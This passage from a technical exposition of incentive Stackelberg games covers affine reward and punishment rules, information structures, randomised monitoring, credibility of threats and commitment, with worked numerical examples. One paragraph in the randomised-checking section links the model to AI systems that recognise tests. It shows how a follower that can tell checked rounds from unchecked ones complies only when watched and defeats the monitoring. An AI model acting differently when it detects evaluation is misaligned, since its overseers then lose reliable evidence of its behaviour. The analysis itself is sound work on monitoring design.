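The function $R(t,\tau)$ sets how strongly the leader reacts at time $t$ to a deviation at time $\tau$. For $R$ to stay finite, the follower's influence on its own cost must shrink to zero towards the end, at least as fast as the remaining time does.

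*Model-free Resilient Controller Design based on Incentive Feedback Stackelberg Game and Q-learning* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives an explicit formula for the slope matrix in a linear-quadratic game that never ends. The leader is the supervisory controller of an industrial plant, and the follower is a lower-level controller that an attacker has reprogrammed. The formula is the same gradient condition with the follower's future costs included. Because one fixed matrix has to work in every state the plant might reach, the formula applies only if the leader has exactly as many inputs as the system has state variables.

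In a hierarchy with more than two levels, the leader's rule must still work after each lower level responds in turn. *Static multilevel reverse Stackelberg games* (2022) extends the tangent condition to three levels, requiring the target to be better for the middle player than any other outcome the leader's rule allows.

### Random disturbances

If chance affects the costs, the target depends on what the players observe. Ho and colleagues assumed that the leader knows everything the follower knows, so it can work out what the follower should do in each case. A constant slope may not be able to satisfy the gradient condition for every observation, so they let the slope vary with the observation, as in the example with slope $(1 + 3x)/h$.

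*Affine Incentive Schemes for Stochastic Systems with Dynamic Information* (Basar, 1984) proved a more general result. Both players observe a signal $z$ about an unknown quantity $x$. The leader also sees the follower's action and may have private information. If the follower's cost is strictly convex and its expected value changes with the leader's action at the target, then under mild smoothness conditions the leader has an optimal rule that is affine in the follower's action. The rule may depend on the signals in a more complicated way.

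One of Basar's examples is short enough to check by hand. The follower's cost is

$$\tfrac12 u_L^2 + u_L u_F + 2u_F^2 + u_L x + 2u_F x,$$

and the signal is $z = x + w$, where $x$ and the noise $w$ are independent, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The best estimate of $x$ is therefore $z/2$. Basar leaves the target general. Suppose that the leader wants $u_L = z$ and $u_F = z/2$. At that point the expected derivatives are $4z$ with respect to the follower's action and $2z$ with respect to the leader's, so the slope is −2 and the rule is

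$$u_L = z - 2\left(u_F - \tfrac{z}{2}\right) = 2z - 2u_F.$$

The follower's expected cost becomes $2u_F^2 - 2zu_F$ plus terms it cannot change, and this is smallest at $u_F = z/2$, as intended.

The leader can also use private information without disturbing the result. Let $y$ be the part of its private signal that cannot be predicted from $z$. If the leader adds a multiple of $y$ to its action, the follower, which does not know $y$, averages over it and still chooses $z/2$. Basar found a second affine rule for the same problem, whose slope also depends on the private information. Problems in which the follower knows something the leader does not require different methods.

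### Several followers

A leader with several followers usually has to assume that they will reach a Nash equilibrium among themselves after it announces its rule. It is often easy to find a rule that makes the leader's target outcome an equilibrium, but the same rule may also allow other equilibria.

Suppose the worked example had two followers, each with the same cost as before, and the leader wanted both to play 5 while its single action stayed at 0. The rule

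$$u_L = 2(u_1 - 5) + 2(u_2 - 5)$$

looks like the natural extension. If follower 2 plays 5, follower 1 faces the old rule and plays 5 as well. But the rule depends only on the total. If follower 2 plays 0, follower 1's best response is 10, and if follower 1 plays 10, follower 2 is happy to stay at 0. Follower 2 then pays nothing, follower 1 pays 100, and the leader, if it bears the squared error for each follower, pays 50. In fact every pair of actions that adds up to 10 is an equilibrium.

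The difficulty disappears if the leader has a separate action for each follower and sets $u_{L,i} = 2u_i - 10$. In their survey, Groot and colleagues describe another solution, in which the rule makes the followers' costs identical apart from a constant, so that the leader in effect faces one follower. The conditions for this are restrictive.

The rule above also becomes more sensitive to measurement error as the number of followers grows. With $N$ followers and one common action, it becomes $u_L = 2N(\text{average} - 5)$, because a single follower barely changes the average and the leader has to react strongly to that change to influence the follower's choice. With a thousand followers, an error of 0.01 in the measured average would shift the leader's action by 20.

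Xiang and Shi (2025), in *Robust Incentive Stackelberg Mean Field Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Differential Game with Model Uncertainty*, avoid this by giving the leader a separate action for each follower, based on a common rule:

$$u_{L,i} = \bar u_L + B\,(u_{F,i} - \bar u_F).$$

The targets $\bar u_L$ and $\bar u_F$ are now population averages that change with the state of the system. The leader chooses $B$ so that the average of the followers' best responses equals the average it wants. It does not need to calculate a separate target for each follower, just as a government can set one carbon tax schedule for all firms. The model also includes random noise and an unknown disturbance to the leader's own system, which the leader treats as an opponent trying to raise its cost. If the equations for $B$ have a solution, the outcome approaches the leader's optimum as the number of followers grows.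 Xiang and Shi can replace the population by its average only if the noise in each follower's dynamics does not depend on that follower's state or actions.

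## How much does the leader's power depend on what it can observe?

The rule $u_L = 2u_F - 10$ works only if the leader learns what the follower did. A real supervisor may see the follower's action, only its effects, or nothing until the game is over. The information structure of a game specifies what each player observes and remembers when it acts.

### Four information structures

Suppose a game runs over stages $k = 0, 1, 2, \dots$ and the players' actions change a state $x_k$, such as a temperature or a stock level. Zheng and colleagues distinguish four cases.

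| Information structure | What the leader sees | What the leader can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Open-loop | The starting conditions | The best schedule fixed in advance |
| Feedback | The current state | Usually less than its optimum |
| Closed-loop with memory | The current state and all earlier ones | Often its optimum |
| Direct observation | The follower's actions | Its optimum, if it can punish deviations |

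In the feedback case, where the leader has no memory, there is usually no single rule that is best from every starting state. The common remedy is to require a rule that is optimal from each stage onward, and to find it by working backward from the last stage. The leader generally does worse with this rule than with one that uses memory, but it is easier to compute and works better under disturbances.

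### How memory reveals an action

Take two controllers that both work to remove an error $x_k$:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + u_L(k) + u_F(k).$$

At each stage the leader's cost is $x_k^2 + 4u_L^2 + 4u_F^2$ and the follower's is $x_k^2 + 8u_F^2$, and each player sums its costs over infinitely many stages. The leader prefers to share the work equally because its cost gives both players' efforts the same weight. The follower's cost gives a heavy weight to its own effort and none to the leader's. At the leader's optimum, each player removes a quarter of the error $x_k$ at every stage, so an initial error of 8 shrinks to 4, 2, 1 and so on, and the leader's total cost is 128.

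If the leader announces that it will remove its quarter of the error, $u_L = -x_k/4$, the follower's best response is to remove only about 14% of the error at each stage, and the leader's cost rises to about 135.3. No other fixed multiple of the current error gives the leader a noticeably lower cost.

A leader that also remembers the previous error can announce

$$u_L(k) = -\tfrac14 x_k + \left(x_k - \tfrac12 x_{k-1}\right) = \tfrac34 x_k - \tfrac12 x_{k-1}$$

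from the second stage on. While both controllers do their share, the error halves at every stage, the bracket is zero, and the leader does the same quarter as before. But if the follower does nothing at the first stage, the error falls only from 8 to 6. The rule then gives $u_L = +0.5$ where the earlier one would have given −1.5. The leader stops helping, and the follower, which also pays for the error, has to make up the difference.

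If the follower removes slightly less than its quarter at the first stage, $2 - \delta$ instead of 2, it saves $32\delta$ in effort. Under the memoryless rule, this adds only $12.8\delta$ to its later costs, so it gains by removing less. Under the rule with memory, it adds $32\delta$, which cancels the saving. The same balance holds at every later stage, so the follower's best response is to remove its full quarter, and the leader's cost returns to 128.

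A leader's strategy can be written as different formulas that give the same actions along the intended path but different ones off it. Control theorists call these formulas representations of the strategy. According to Basar and Olsder, earlier researchers could not write down the follower's response to an arbitrary rule with memory, so they fixed the form of the rule in advance and got complicated equations that depended on the likely starting states. In 1979, Basar and Selbuz instead computed the leader's optimum first, then searched among its representations for one that made the follower's part of that optimum the follower's best response. For a class of games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, they found that remembering one previous state was enough.

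Ho and colleagues credit the other two independent solutions to Papavassilopoulos and Cruz, and to Tolwinski's *Closed-loop Stackelberg solution to a multistage linear-quadratic game* (1981). The leader in these games never sees the follower's action, but in the example it can recover the action by subtraction, because $u_F(k) = x_{k+1} - x_k - u_L(k)$. The general calculation took longer to simplify. In *Closed-Loop Stackelberg Strategy for Linear-Quadratic Leader-Follower Game* (2022), Li, Xu and Zhang still described even the linear case as challenging. They derived an explicit rule with one-step memory from Riccati equations, the standard equations of linear-quadratic control.

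### Detecting and punishing

Zheng and colleagues trace the result to two conditions. The leader must be able to work out what the follower did (detectability) and threaten a punishment severe enough to deter any deviation (enforceability).

Detectability fails when different actions by the follower could have produced the same state. In the example, the subtraction works because only the players' actions change the error. Suppose a disturbance adds 1 after the first stage, so the error is 5 although the follower did its share. A memoryless leader would remove 1.25 of it. The leader with memory removes only 0.25, because its rule responds as if the follower had done less than its share. This is a drawback of memory in noisy systems, and a designer who expects large disturbances may reasonably prefer the feedback solution.

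The leader can enforce its policy only if it still has a suitable action left when it learns of a deviation. This condition fails for deviations in the last period, as well as for the indifferent followers and narrow ranges of action already discussed. Suppose the worked example from the earlier sections is played for ten rounds and the leader reacts one round late. In round ten the follower knows that no reaction will come, so it plays half of whatever the leader plays, and the leader's cost for that round is at least 20, even if it observes the deviation perfectly. The loss is limited to round ten because a leader that keeps its word can still use that round to punish a deviation in round nine.

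How much the last period matters depends on what is still at stake. In the game with the shrinking error, less than a hundredth of the original error remains after seven stages, so a lapse at the tenth does almost no harm. In the worked example, the stakes are the same in every round, and the loss in the last round is 20 however long the game lasts.

Both conditions rely on the leader carrying out its punishment. *A Stackelberg solution of dynamic games* (Tolwinski, 1983) restricts the solution to situations where a binding contract ensures that it does.

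### What the leader can enforce

When the leader cannot punish the follower enough to reach its own optimum, it needs to know which outcomes it can still reach. Chang and Luh (1984), in *Derivation of Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Single-Stage Stackelberg Games*, defined the inducible region as the set of outcomes the leader can bring about with some rule. They assumed the leader sees the follower's action exactly.

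To find the region, take each action the follower might choose and ask how high the leader could drive the follower's cost in reply. The follower's safest action is the one for which this worst case is lowest:

$$M = \inf_{u_F} \, \sup_{u_L} \, J_F(u_L, u_F).$$

The follower can always keep its cost to about $M$, so the leader cannot induce any outcome that costs the follower more. The leader can induce any outcome that costs the follower less than $M$ by threatening to answer any deviation with the worst-case response. If an outcome costs the follower exactly $M$, the follower may be indifferent between complying and switching to its safest action, so a cautious leader will choose an outcome that costs the follower slightly less.

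In the worked example, $J_F = u_L^2 + u_F^2 - u_L u_F$. If the leader's action has no limits, $M$ is infinite and the leader can induce any outcome. With the limits of −4 and 4 considered earlier, $M = 16$, and the leader's optimum lies outside the region it can induce. The best outcome on the boundary is roughly $u_L = 0.36$ and $u_F = 4.17$, which gives the leader a cost of about 0.82, and the leader can get as close to this outcome as it likes. With limits of −1 and 1, the leader's cost rises to about 15.1.

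A moderate limit on punishment thus leaves this leader only slightly worse off, even though it prevents the leader from achieving the optimum. Chang and Luh acknowledge that related ideas had appeared in the Russian literature and that Tolwinski had already derived a region that differs from theirs only on the boundary.

### Seeing part of what the follower does

A follower often has several actions, of which the leader sees only some combination. Zheng and Basar (1982), in *Existence and derivation of optimal affine incentive schemes for Stackelberg games*, solved this problem for linear observations $y = N u_F$, where $N$ is a matrix with fewer rows than the follower has actions. The leader can reward or punish only changes in $y$. Among all the actions that produce the same $y$, the follower picks the cheapest for itself:

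$$u_F^*(u_L, y) = \arg\min_{u_F} J_F(u_L, u_F) \quad \text{subject to} \quad N u_F = y.$$

Substituting this into both cost functions gives a new game in which the follower's only decision is $y$, and the leader sees $y$ perfectly. The method of the previous section then applies. The lowest cost the leader can hope for is

$$\min_{u_L,\, y} \; J_L\big(u_L, u_F^*(u_L, y)\big),$$

and if the follower's original cost is strictly convex and the new game meets the usual smoothness and derivative conditions, an affine rule achieves it.

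Suppose the follower divides its effort between an easy task $a$ and a hard task $b$, and the leader wants 5 units of each:

$$J_L = (a-5)^2 + (b-5)^2 + u_L^2, \qquad J_F = u_L^2 + a^2 + 3b^2 - u_L(a+b).$$

If the leader sees only the total $y = a + b$, the follower does three quarters of the total on the easy task. The leader's cost becomes $(3y/4 - 5)^2 + (y/4 - 5)^2 + u_L^2$, which is lowest at $y = 8$ and $u_L = 0$. The leader can enforce this total with the rule $u_L = 1.5(y - 8)$. The follower then does 6 units of the easy task and 2 of the hard one, and the leader's cost is 10. If the leader instead enforced a total of 10, the sum of its targets for the two tasks, its cost would be 12.5, because three quarters of the extra effort would go to the easy task, which is already above its target of 5.

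| What the leader sees | Easy task | Hard task | $u_L$ | Leader's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both tasks | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the total | 6 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Only the hard task | 1 | 5 | 2 | 20 |
| Only the easy task | 5 | 0.14 | 0.81 | 24.3 |
| Neither | 1.30 | 0.43 | 2.61 | 41.3 |

In each of the three middle rows, the leader observes one number, but some of these numbers are much more useful to it than others. A leader that can make only one measurement should work out how the follower would respond to each before choosing. In this example, measuring the hard task is better than measuring the easy one, because the follower does some of the easy task anyway to benefit from the leader's action.

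The leader's observation may also be random. Basar (1989), in *Stochastic Incentive Problems with Partial Dynamic Information and Multiple Levels of Hierarchy*, studied a leader that sees only a random linear combination of two subordinates' decisions. He found that under reasonable conditions the leader still has an optimal policy that is linear in that measurement.

### Checking at random

A leader may be able to observe the follower's action perfectly but not every time. Suppose that in the worked example it checks with probability $p$. If it checks, it plays $u_L = B(u_F - 5)$, and otherwise it plays 0. The follower has to act before it knows whether there will be a check, so it minimises its expected cost

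$$u_F^2 + p\left[B^2(u_F - 5)^2 - B(u_F - 5)u_F\right].$$

At $u_F = 5$ the derivative is $10 - 5pB$. Setting this to zero gives $B = 2/p$, so the slope is 4 if the leader checks one time in two and 20 if it checks one time in ten. With this slope the follower's expected cost is $25 + (4/p - 1)(u_F - 5)^2$, which is lowest at $u_F = 5$, so the leader reaches its optimum, at zero cost, however rarely it checks.

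Rare checks make mistakes expensive, though. The table shows what happens if the follower plays 4 by accident.

| Chance of a check | Slope | $u_L$ if checked | Leader's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −2 | 5 |
| 1/2 | 4 | −4 | 9 |
| 1/10 | 20 | −20 | 41 |
| 1/100 | 200 | −200 | 401 |

The leader also needs a wider range of actions when it checks less often. If $u_L$ must stay between $-R$ and $R$, a follower that plays 0 has an expected cost of at most $pR^2$, so the leader cannot make it accept a cost of 25 unless $R$ is at least $5/\sqrt{p}$. That minimum is about 7.1 if the leader checks half the time and 15.8 if it checks one time in ten.

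These results all depend on the follower not knowing which rounds the leader will check. The same assumption matters for AI systems that can recognise tests. Suppose the leader checks half the rounds with a slope of 4 and the follower can tell which ones. In unchecked rounds the follower plays 0, and the leader's cost is 25. In checked rounds the slope is too steep, and the follower overshoots to about 5.4. The leader's average cost is about 13.8. If the leader checks only one round in ten, its average cost rises to about 23.1, which is worse than the 20 it could have had by announcing a fixed action and never checking.

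A weak clue does much less harm. Suppose the leader checks in half the rounds, and a clue moves the follower's estimate of the chance of a check from 50% to 25% or 75%, equally often. The follower then plays about 4.4 or 5.25, and the leader's average cost is only about 1.4. The leader can therefore tolerate some leakage about its schedule, as long as the follower remains unsure in every round.

*Signaling-based Robust Incentive Designs with Randomized Monitoring* (Sanjari, Bose and Başar, 2023) proves a more general result. The follower privately observes something relevant to both players' costs, reports it to the leader, and then acts. The leader can verify the report only some of the time, and sees the follower's action only some of the time. The leader uses the true observation when it has it and the report otherwise. When it can verify the report, it adjusts its own action in proportion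 to any discrepancy between the report and the true observation. When it also sees the follower's action, it makes a similar adjustment for any deviation from the target.

Under convexity and smoothness conditions, such a rule can induce both honest reporting and the action the leader wants, provided there is some chance that both checks happen together. In Sanjari and colleagues' worked example, the adjustments are inversely proportional to that chance, as in the calculation above. The leader must know the follower's cost function exactly to calculate these adjustments. Sanjari and colleagues also stress that the leader in general cannot reach its optimum if the follower sees whether the checks are working.

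### Paying for information

Observation usually takes resources, so the leader has to decide how much to observe. *Harnessing Information in Incentive Design* (Velicheti, Bose and Başar, 2025) compares buying information with letting the follower volunteer it. In its model, the follower knows which of two states the world is in, and the leader knows only their probabilities. As before, the leader announces how it will react to the follower's action.

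In one example, the leader wants the same action from the follower in both states but needs a different action of its own in each. Its cost is 1 if its own action fits the state and 5 if it does not. The first state has probability 0.75, so a leader that does not know the state chooses the action that fits the first, and its expected cost is $0.75 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 5 = 2$. Knowing the state would reduce the expected cost from 2 to 1.

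Velicheti and colleagues then let the leader buy a signal, at a price that rises with how much the signal reduces uncertainty. At the price they chose, the best purchase is a noisy signal that moves the leader's probability for the first state to either 0.87 or 0.01. The leader's total cost, including the purchase, is 1.88, so buying hardly helps. But if the follower can commit in advance to a way of reporting the state, it chooses to reveal everything. This cuts the follower's expected cost from 2 to 1.75, because it too does better when the leader's action fits the second state. The leader's cost falls to 1 without it paying for any information.

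In another of their examples, full disclosure would raise the follower's cost from 2.6 to 3, so the follower reveals nothing. The leader's cost stays at 2.6, although it would be 1 if the leader knew the state. When they replaced the two states with a continuous quantity and let the follower choose how much noise to add to its report, the follower chose either no noise or so much that the report was useless, depending on how heavily its action weighed in the leader's cost. Before deciding whether to pay for monitoring, a leader should therefore work out whether the follower would benefit from telling it the truth.

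## When will a follower believe the leader's threats?

Every scheme so far assumes that the leader does what it announced. In the worked example, the follower plays 5 because it expects the leader to apply the rule $u_L = 2u_F - 10$. If the follower plays 0 instead, the rule requires the leader to play −10, at a cost of 25 + 100 = 125. If the leader ignores the rule and plays 0, its cost is only 25. The follower has already moved, so punishing it gains the leader nothing. A follower that can work this out expects the leader to relent, so it plays 0 and reduces its own cost from 25 to 0.

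The leader then gets the same outcome as in simultaneous play. It would have done better with the ordinary Stackelberg solution, at a cost of 20, provided it could play 2 first and not change it afterward.

### Why the leader changes its mind

An announced action can affect the leader's cost directly, and also through what the follower does in anticipation of it. When the leader plans a fixed action in advance, it balances the two effects:

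$$\frac{\partial J_L}{\partial u_L} + \frac{\partial J_L}{\partial u_F}\,\frac{du_F}{du_L} = 0.$$

In the worked example, the ordinary Stackelberg solution $u_L = 2$, $u_F = 1$ satisfies the leader's first-order condition, $4 + (-8)(\tfrac12) = 0$. Once the follower has acted, $u_F$ is fixed, so the second term disappears and the leader would rather return to $u_L = 0$. A plan is time-inconsistent if it is optimal at the start but no longer optimal when the leader recomputes it midway.

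In ordinary optimal control, anyone who recomputes an optimal plan halfway through gets the rest of the same plan, a property called the principle of optimality. Cruz credits Simaan and Cruz with finding that the principle generally fails for a Stackelberg leader, although it holds for the follower as long as the leader sticks to its strategy. A leader that can recompute at regular intervals may carry out only the first step of each plan. Cruz's remedy was the feedback solution of the previous section, which never includes a step the leader will later want to revise.

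Kydland and Prescott showed how much damage the problem can do in economic policy. In one of their examples, a government doesn't want people to build houses on a flood plain, but once the houses are there, it will pay for dams and levees. People who foresee this build there even if the government announces that there will be no levees, because they don't believe the announcement.

Their main example concerns inflation. Unemployment falls below its natural rate only when inflation is higher than people expected. Suppose the natural rate is 5%, each point of surprise inflation lowers unemployment by one point, and the government wants to minimise the sum of the squares of unemployment and inflation. If it could commit to zero inflation, the sum would be 25. But if people expect zero, it can cut the sum to 12.5 by choosing inflation of 2.5%. People foresee this and raise their expectations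 to 5%, the point at which the government no longer gains by surprising them. Inflation and unemployment are then both 5%, and the sum is 50.

A leader that learns from experience does not necessarily do better. Kydland and Prescott simulated a government that estimates how firms invest, chooses the best investment tax credit assuming firms will keep investing the same way, and repeats both steps after firms adapt. In one simulation, the economy did better for two rounds, then deteriorated, and ended up clearly worse than if the government had left the credit unchanged. In another, the fluctuations grew with every round.

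### Threats that nobody expects to test

If the leader cannot bind itself, its rule and the follower's choice of 5 still form a Nash equilibrium. The follower cannot gain by deviating from 5 while the leader applies the rule, and the leader cannot gain by dropping the rule while the follower plays 5, because its cost is already zero. The weakness is that the leader might not apply the rule if the follower did deviate, which never happens in equilibrium.

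The economist Reinhard Selten introduced subgame perfect equilibrium to exclude such cases, and gave it that name in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975). It requires the strategies to be an equilibrium in every subgame, which is what remains of the game after any series of moves that everyone has seen. After $u_F = 0$, the leader's best action is 0, so a strategy of playing −10 there cannot be part of a subgame perfect equilibrium. In the only subgame perfect equilibrium of the one-shot game, the leader plays 0 after every follower move and the follower plays 0.

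*Credibility in Stackelberg games* (Luh, Zheng and Ho, 1984) applies a similar test to single-stage leader-follower games. It calls a leader's strategy fully credible if the strategy satisfies the principle of optimality, and proves that only a very restricted class of games has such a strategy.

When the leader acts second, a fully credible rule has to be the leader's best response to each action of the follower, so the leader's cost function determines the whole rule and leaves nothing to design. A smooth rule that induces the leader's optimum must also have the slope $B$ that the follower's cost function requires at the target. These two slopes need not be equal. In the worked example, the leader's best response has a slope of 0, but the follower's cost function requires a slope of 2. The slopes would be equal if the leader's cost were $(u_F - 5)^2 + (u_L - 2u_F + 10)^2$, because following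 the rule would then minimize the leader's cost for every action of the follower.

Full credibility is a demanding standard, since people sometimes carry out threats that hurt themselves. Stefański (1986), in *Cooperative Agreements and Credibility in Dynamic Socio-Economic Systems*, proposed a measure of degree. It divides what a player would lose by retaliating instead of playing its best response by the whole range of payoffs it could receive. The threat is credible if this fraction is no larger than the player's "determination", the largest fraction it is willing to lose. Suppose limits on the actions kept the leader's cost between 0 and 125. Answering $u_F = 0$ with −10 would sacrifice 80% of that range, while the crude threat of playing 6 would sacrifice 29%.

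Players have to guess how determined the other side is, so a player can gain by seeming more determined than it is. However, Stefański warns that an exaggerated bluff may not be believed. Only passive adaptation to the other player's deviation gets the highest credibility score, and a player that adapts this way has in effect become the follower.

### Punishments the leader would like to carry out

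A leader can avoid the problem if punishing is in its own interest. Researchers who study "incentive equilibria" look for such cases among equals, such as countries sharing a fishery. The players agree on a target, and each announces how it will react if the other departs from it. In *On the Existence of Credible Incentive Equilibria*, Jean-Marie and Tidball (2004) use a weak test of credibility. After a deviation, a player must do at least as well by reacting as announced as by sticking to its agreed action, but the reaction does not have to be its best response.

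Even so, they found that smooth rules, including affine ones, almost never pass at an efficient agreement, where neither player could do better without the other doing worse. The exception is an outcome where small changes in either player's action bring neither player a first-order gain or loss, as when both already want the same thing. Rules with a kink at the target often pass for small deviations.

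The duopoly from the first section shows why the kink matters. Suppose the two firms agree to make 3 units each, for a profit of 18 each. If one firm secretly raises its output to 4 while the other stays at 3, the cheat earns 20 and the other earns 15. If the other also goes to 4, both earn 16. Matching the increase therefore punishes the cheat and leaves the punisher better off than doing nothing. But an affine rule would also require a firm to match a cut. If its rival went down to 2, the firm would earn 16 by following and 21 by staying at 3, so nobody would expect it to follow. Under a credible rule, a firm matches increases and ignores cuts. D. K. Osborne proposed a rule of this kind for cartels in 1976, and noted that it usually loses its credibility for large deviations. In this example, it does so when the cheat adds more than 1.5 units. At 2 extra units, the punisher would earn 10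 by matching and 12 by doing nothing.

Jean-Marie and Tidball extended the analysis to continuous-time games in which the players fix their schedules in advance. In one of their models, each player benefits from its own activity but is harmed by a stock, such as pollution, that both players' activities build up. If the two players are identical and keep their activity constant, the kinked rule remains credible at least until one of them doubles its agreed level.

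The cartel's punishment is credible because each firm was holding back output it wanted to sell, and it punishes by selling that output. The leader in the worked example holds nothing back at its optimum, but it could create something to withhold by offering a payment. Suppose money counts equally in both players' costs and the leader offers 6.25 if the follower plays 2.5. This just covers the follower's cost, so a slightly larger payment would persuade it. The leader's cost, including the payment, is $6.25 + 6.25 = 12.5$, compared with 25 if it does nothing. Its threat not to pay a follower that stays at 0 is credible because not paying saves it money.

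The follower now has reason to doubt the promise, because once the follower has played 2.5, the leader would rather keep the money. Shavell and Spier (2002), in *Threats Without Binding Commitment*, studied demands for money in which the threatener can commit neither to carrying out the threat after a refusal nor to dropping it after a payment. The threat extracts nothing if carrying it out would leave the threatener worse off. If carrying it out is profitable, its success depends on whether the threatener can repeat it after being paid.

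### Repetition and reputation

A leader that will meet the follower again has a reason to keep its word. *Credibility and rationality of players strategies in multilevel games* (Ho and Tolwinski, 1982) studies threats in an infinitely repeated game where the leader acts second.

Suppose the worked example repeats with no known last round, and the follower treats a single failure to punish as proof that the leader will never punish. It then plays 0 for good. Let $\delta$ be the leader's discount factor, the weight it gives to a cost in the next round relative to the same cost now. After a deviation to 0, punishing costs the leader 125 now and nothing later, because the follower goes back to 5. Relenting costs 25 now and 25 in every later round. Punishing is worthwhile if

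$$125 \le 25 + 25\delta + 25\delta^2 + \dots = \frac{25}{1-\delta}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta \ge 0.8.$$

If $\delta$ reflects only the chance that there will be another round, the relationship has to last five rounds on average.

A follower can test the rule with a larger deviation, such as playing −1, which requires the leader to play −12 at a cost of 180. With $\delta = 0.8$, relenting would cost the leader 36 now and the equivalent of 100 later, so it relents, and the follower escapes the rule for good at a cost of 1. A punishment proportional to the deviation therefore becomes less believable as the deviation grows. The leader can fix this by capping its reaction, for example by following the affine rule but never moving its action further than 7 from zero. A follower that triggers the full punishment then has a cost of at least 36.75, still well above 25.

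If keeping its word lowers the leader's payoff by $c$ now and breaking it lowers that payoff by $\ell$ in every later round, the leader keeps its word when its discount factor $\delta$ is at least $c/(c + \ell)$.

| What the leader has announced | Cost of keeping its word ($c$) | Loss per later round ($\ell$) | Smallest $\delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affine rule, after a deviation to 0 | 100 | 25 | 0.80 |
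| Affine rule capped at 7, after any deviation | at most 49 | 25 | 0.66 |
| Payment of 6.25 for playing 2.5 | 6.25 | 12.5 | 0.33 |

A payment is the easiest commitment for a follower to believe, but the leader has to make it in every round. A threat that works costs the leader nothing, so a patient leader will prefer to use threats. An impatient leader may have to pay instead.

Delaying a punishment and spreading it over several rounds lowers the leader's cost further. Suppose the follower plays 0 once, the leader does not respond in that round, and the follower then returns to 5. Ignoring discounting, the leader can cancel the follower's saving of 25 by playing about −3.1 in one later round, which costs the leader 9.5, or about −0.85 in each of five rounds, which costs it 3.6 in total. This works for a follower that has lapsed, but it will not deter one that has decided to stop complying.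 Such a follower plays half the leader's action, and its cost, $\tfrac34 u_L^2$, reaches 25 only if the leader's action is at least about 5.8 in magnitude. The leader therefore needs a heavier punishment in reserve.

All of this depends on the game having no known last round. If both players know that round ten is the last, the leader has no reputation left to protect and will not punish. The follower therefore plays 0 in round ten whatever has happened before, so the leader gains nothing by punishing in round nine either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In the same game, a leader that was certain to keep its word lost only the last round.

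The players' actions may also end the relationship. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) analyses repeated games in which the players' actions affect the chance that the game ends permanently, and finds that reputation can then be worthless even to a patient player whose actions everyone sees perfectly. A supervisor cannot build a reputation by using its harshest penalty if that penalty drives its subordinates away. In the worked example, suppose a punished follower left for good and the leader's cost was then 25 in every round. Punishing would raise the leader's cost by 100 compared with relenting and save nothing later, so no discount factor would make it worthwhile.

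### Tying the leader's hands

The leader can also give up the power to relent, for example by signing the binding contract that Tolwinski's solution requires. But a contract between only the leader and the follower does little to make the threat credible. After the follower has played 0, cancelling the punishment would cut the leader's cost from 125 to 25 and the follower's from 100 to 0. Both would willingly cancel the contract, and the follower knows this before it moves. The contract therefore has to be enforced by someone who does not share in the gain, such as a court, or by a machine that neither side can switch off.

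Kydland and Prescott suggested that a legislature could set rules for monetary and fiscal policy that take effect only after two years, by which time the temptation that prompted a change in the rules would usually have passed. They also wanted the rules to be simple, so that everyone would notice if they were broken. Followers need to be able to check automated rules too, because a follower that cannot tell whether the machine has an override has little reason to fear its threats.

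Partial commitment can help a leader as much as full commitment. Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier (2022), in *The Limits of Commitment*, studied leaders that can commit to a range of actions but not to a particular one. They proved that if the available ranges divide the leader's possible actions into intervals, the leader does no worse than with no commitment and no better than with full commitment to an action. In the worked example, a leader that can promise only to play "at least 2" does as well as in the ordinary Stackelberg solution, because it always wants to play lower and the promise stops it at 2. If the only available promise were "at least 1", the leader would play 1, the follower would play 0.5, and the leader's cost would be 21.25.

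### Punishing by mistake

A leader that cannot relent will also punish a follower by mistake. Suppose a machine applies the affine rule, but in one round in ten its sensor fails and reads 0 whatever the follower does. The machine then plays −10 against a follower that has complied. Knowing this, the follower plays about 4.6 instead of 5, because part of its punishment no longer depends on its behaviour. The leader's average cost rises from 0 to about 10.6, and the follower's from 25 to about 39.6. If the sensor failed in more than about 18% of rounds, the leader would do better to announce a fixed action of 2. When the leader checks less often, it needs larger punishments, so each false alarm does more harm.

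Capping the reaction at 7 also helps here, cutting the leader's average cost with the faulty sensor to about 5.3. The cap cannot go much lower because false alarms raise the follower's cost of complying, so the punishment for a real deviation has to be heavier than it would be with a perfect sensor. A cap of 6 would be enough if the sensor never failed, but with the faulty sensor the follower's expected cost would be about 31 if it complied and only 27 if it played −3 and took the punishment.

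Restoring the leader's discretion to cancel a punishment when it suspects an error would solve the problem of false alarms, but it would also make the threat less credible again, because the leader could always find a reason to suspect an error. A better arrangement is to have someone with no stake in the outcome check the reading before the punishment starts, and to leave the leader no choice once the deviation is confirmed. The delay does little harm if the relationship continues, since the leader can punish in a later round.

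## What happens when the leader misjudges the follower?

The leader calculates its rule from the follower's cost function $J_F$, so any error in $J_F$ carries over into the rule. Even if nobody deceives it, the leader can misjudge the follower because it may have the wrong parameters for $J_F$, the follower may minimise its cost only roughly, or the follower may be indifferent between several responses and pick the one worst for the leader.

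### A wrong number in the follower's cost

Suppose the follower's true cost in the worked example is

$$J_F = u_L^2 + u_F^2 - t\,u_L u_F,$$

where $t$ measures how much the follower gains by moving in the same direction as the leader. The leader believes that $t = 1$ and announces $u_L = 2u_F - 10$. The follower minimises its true cost, so it plays

$$u_F = 5 + \frac{5(t-1)}{5-2t}.$$

The table compares this rule with two alternatives. In the crude threat, the leader plays 0 if the follower plays exactly 5, and plays 6 otherwise. In the other, the leader always plays 2.

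| True $t$ | Follower's action, affine rule | Leader's cost, affine rule | Leader's cost, threat of 6 | Leader's cost, fixed action of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.38 | 2.0 | 0 | 24.3 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 1.2 | 5.38 | 0.7 | 38.0 | 18.4 |
| 1.5 | 6.25 | 7.8 | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| 1.8 | 7.86 | 40.8 | 36.2 | 14.2 |

With no scheme, the leader's cost is 25 for every $t$. The affine rule is therefore still much better than no scheme at $t = 1.5$, but it is worse once $t$ passes about 1.7. At $t = 2.5$ the follower has no best response, because its cost keeps falling the further it goes. Overestimating $t$ does little harm, since the leader's cost is only 5 even at $t = 0$. A leader that is unsure of $t$ should therefore worry more about underestimating it.

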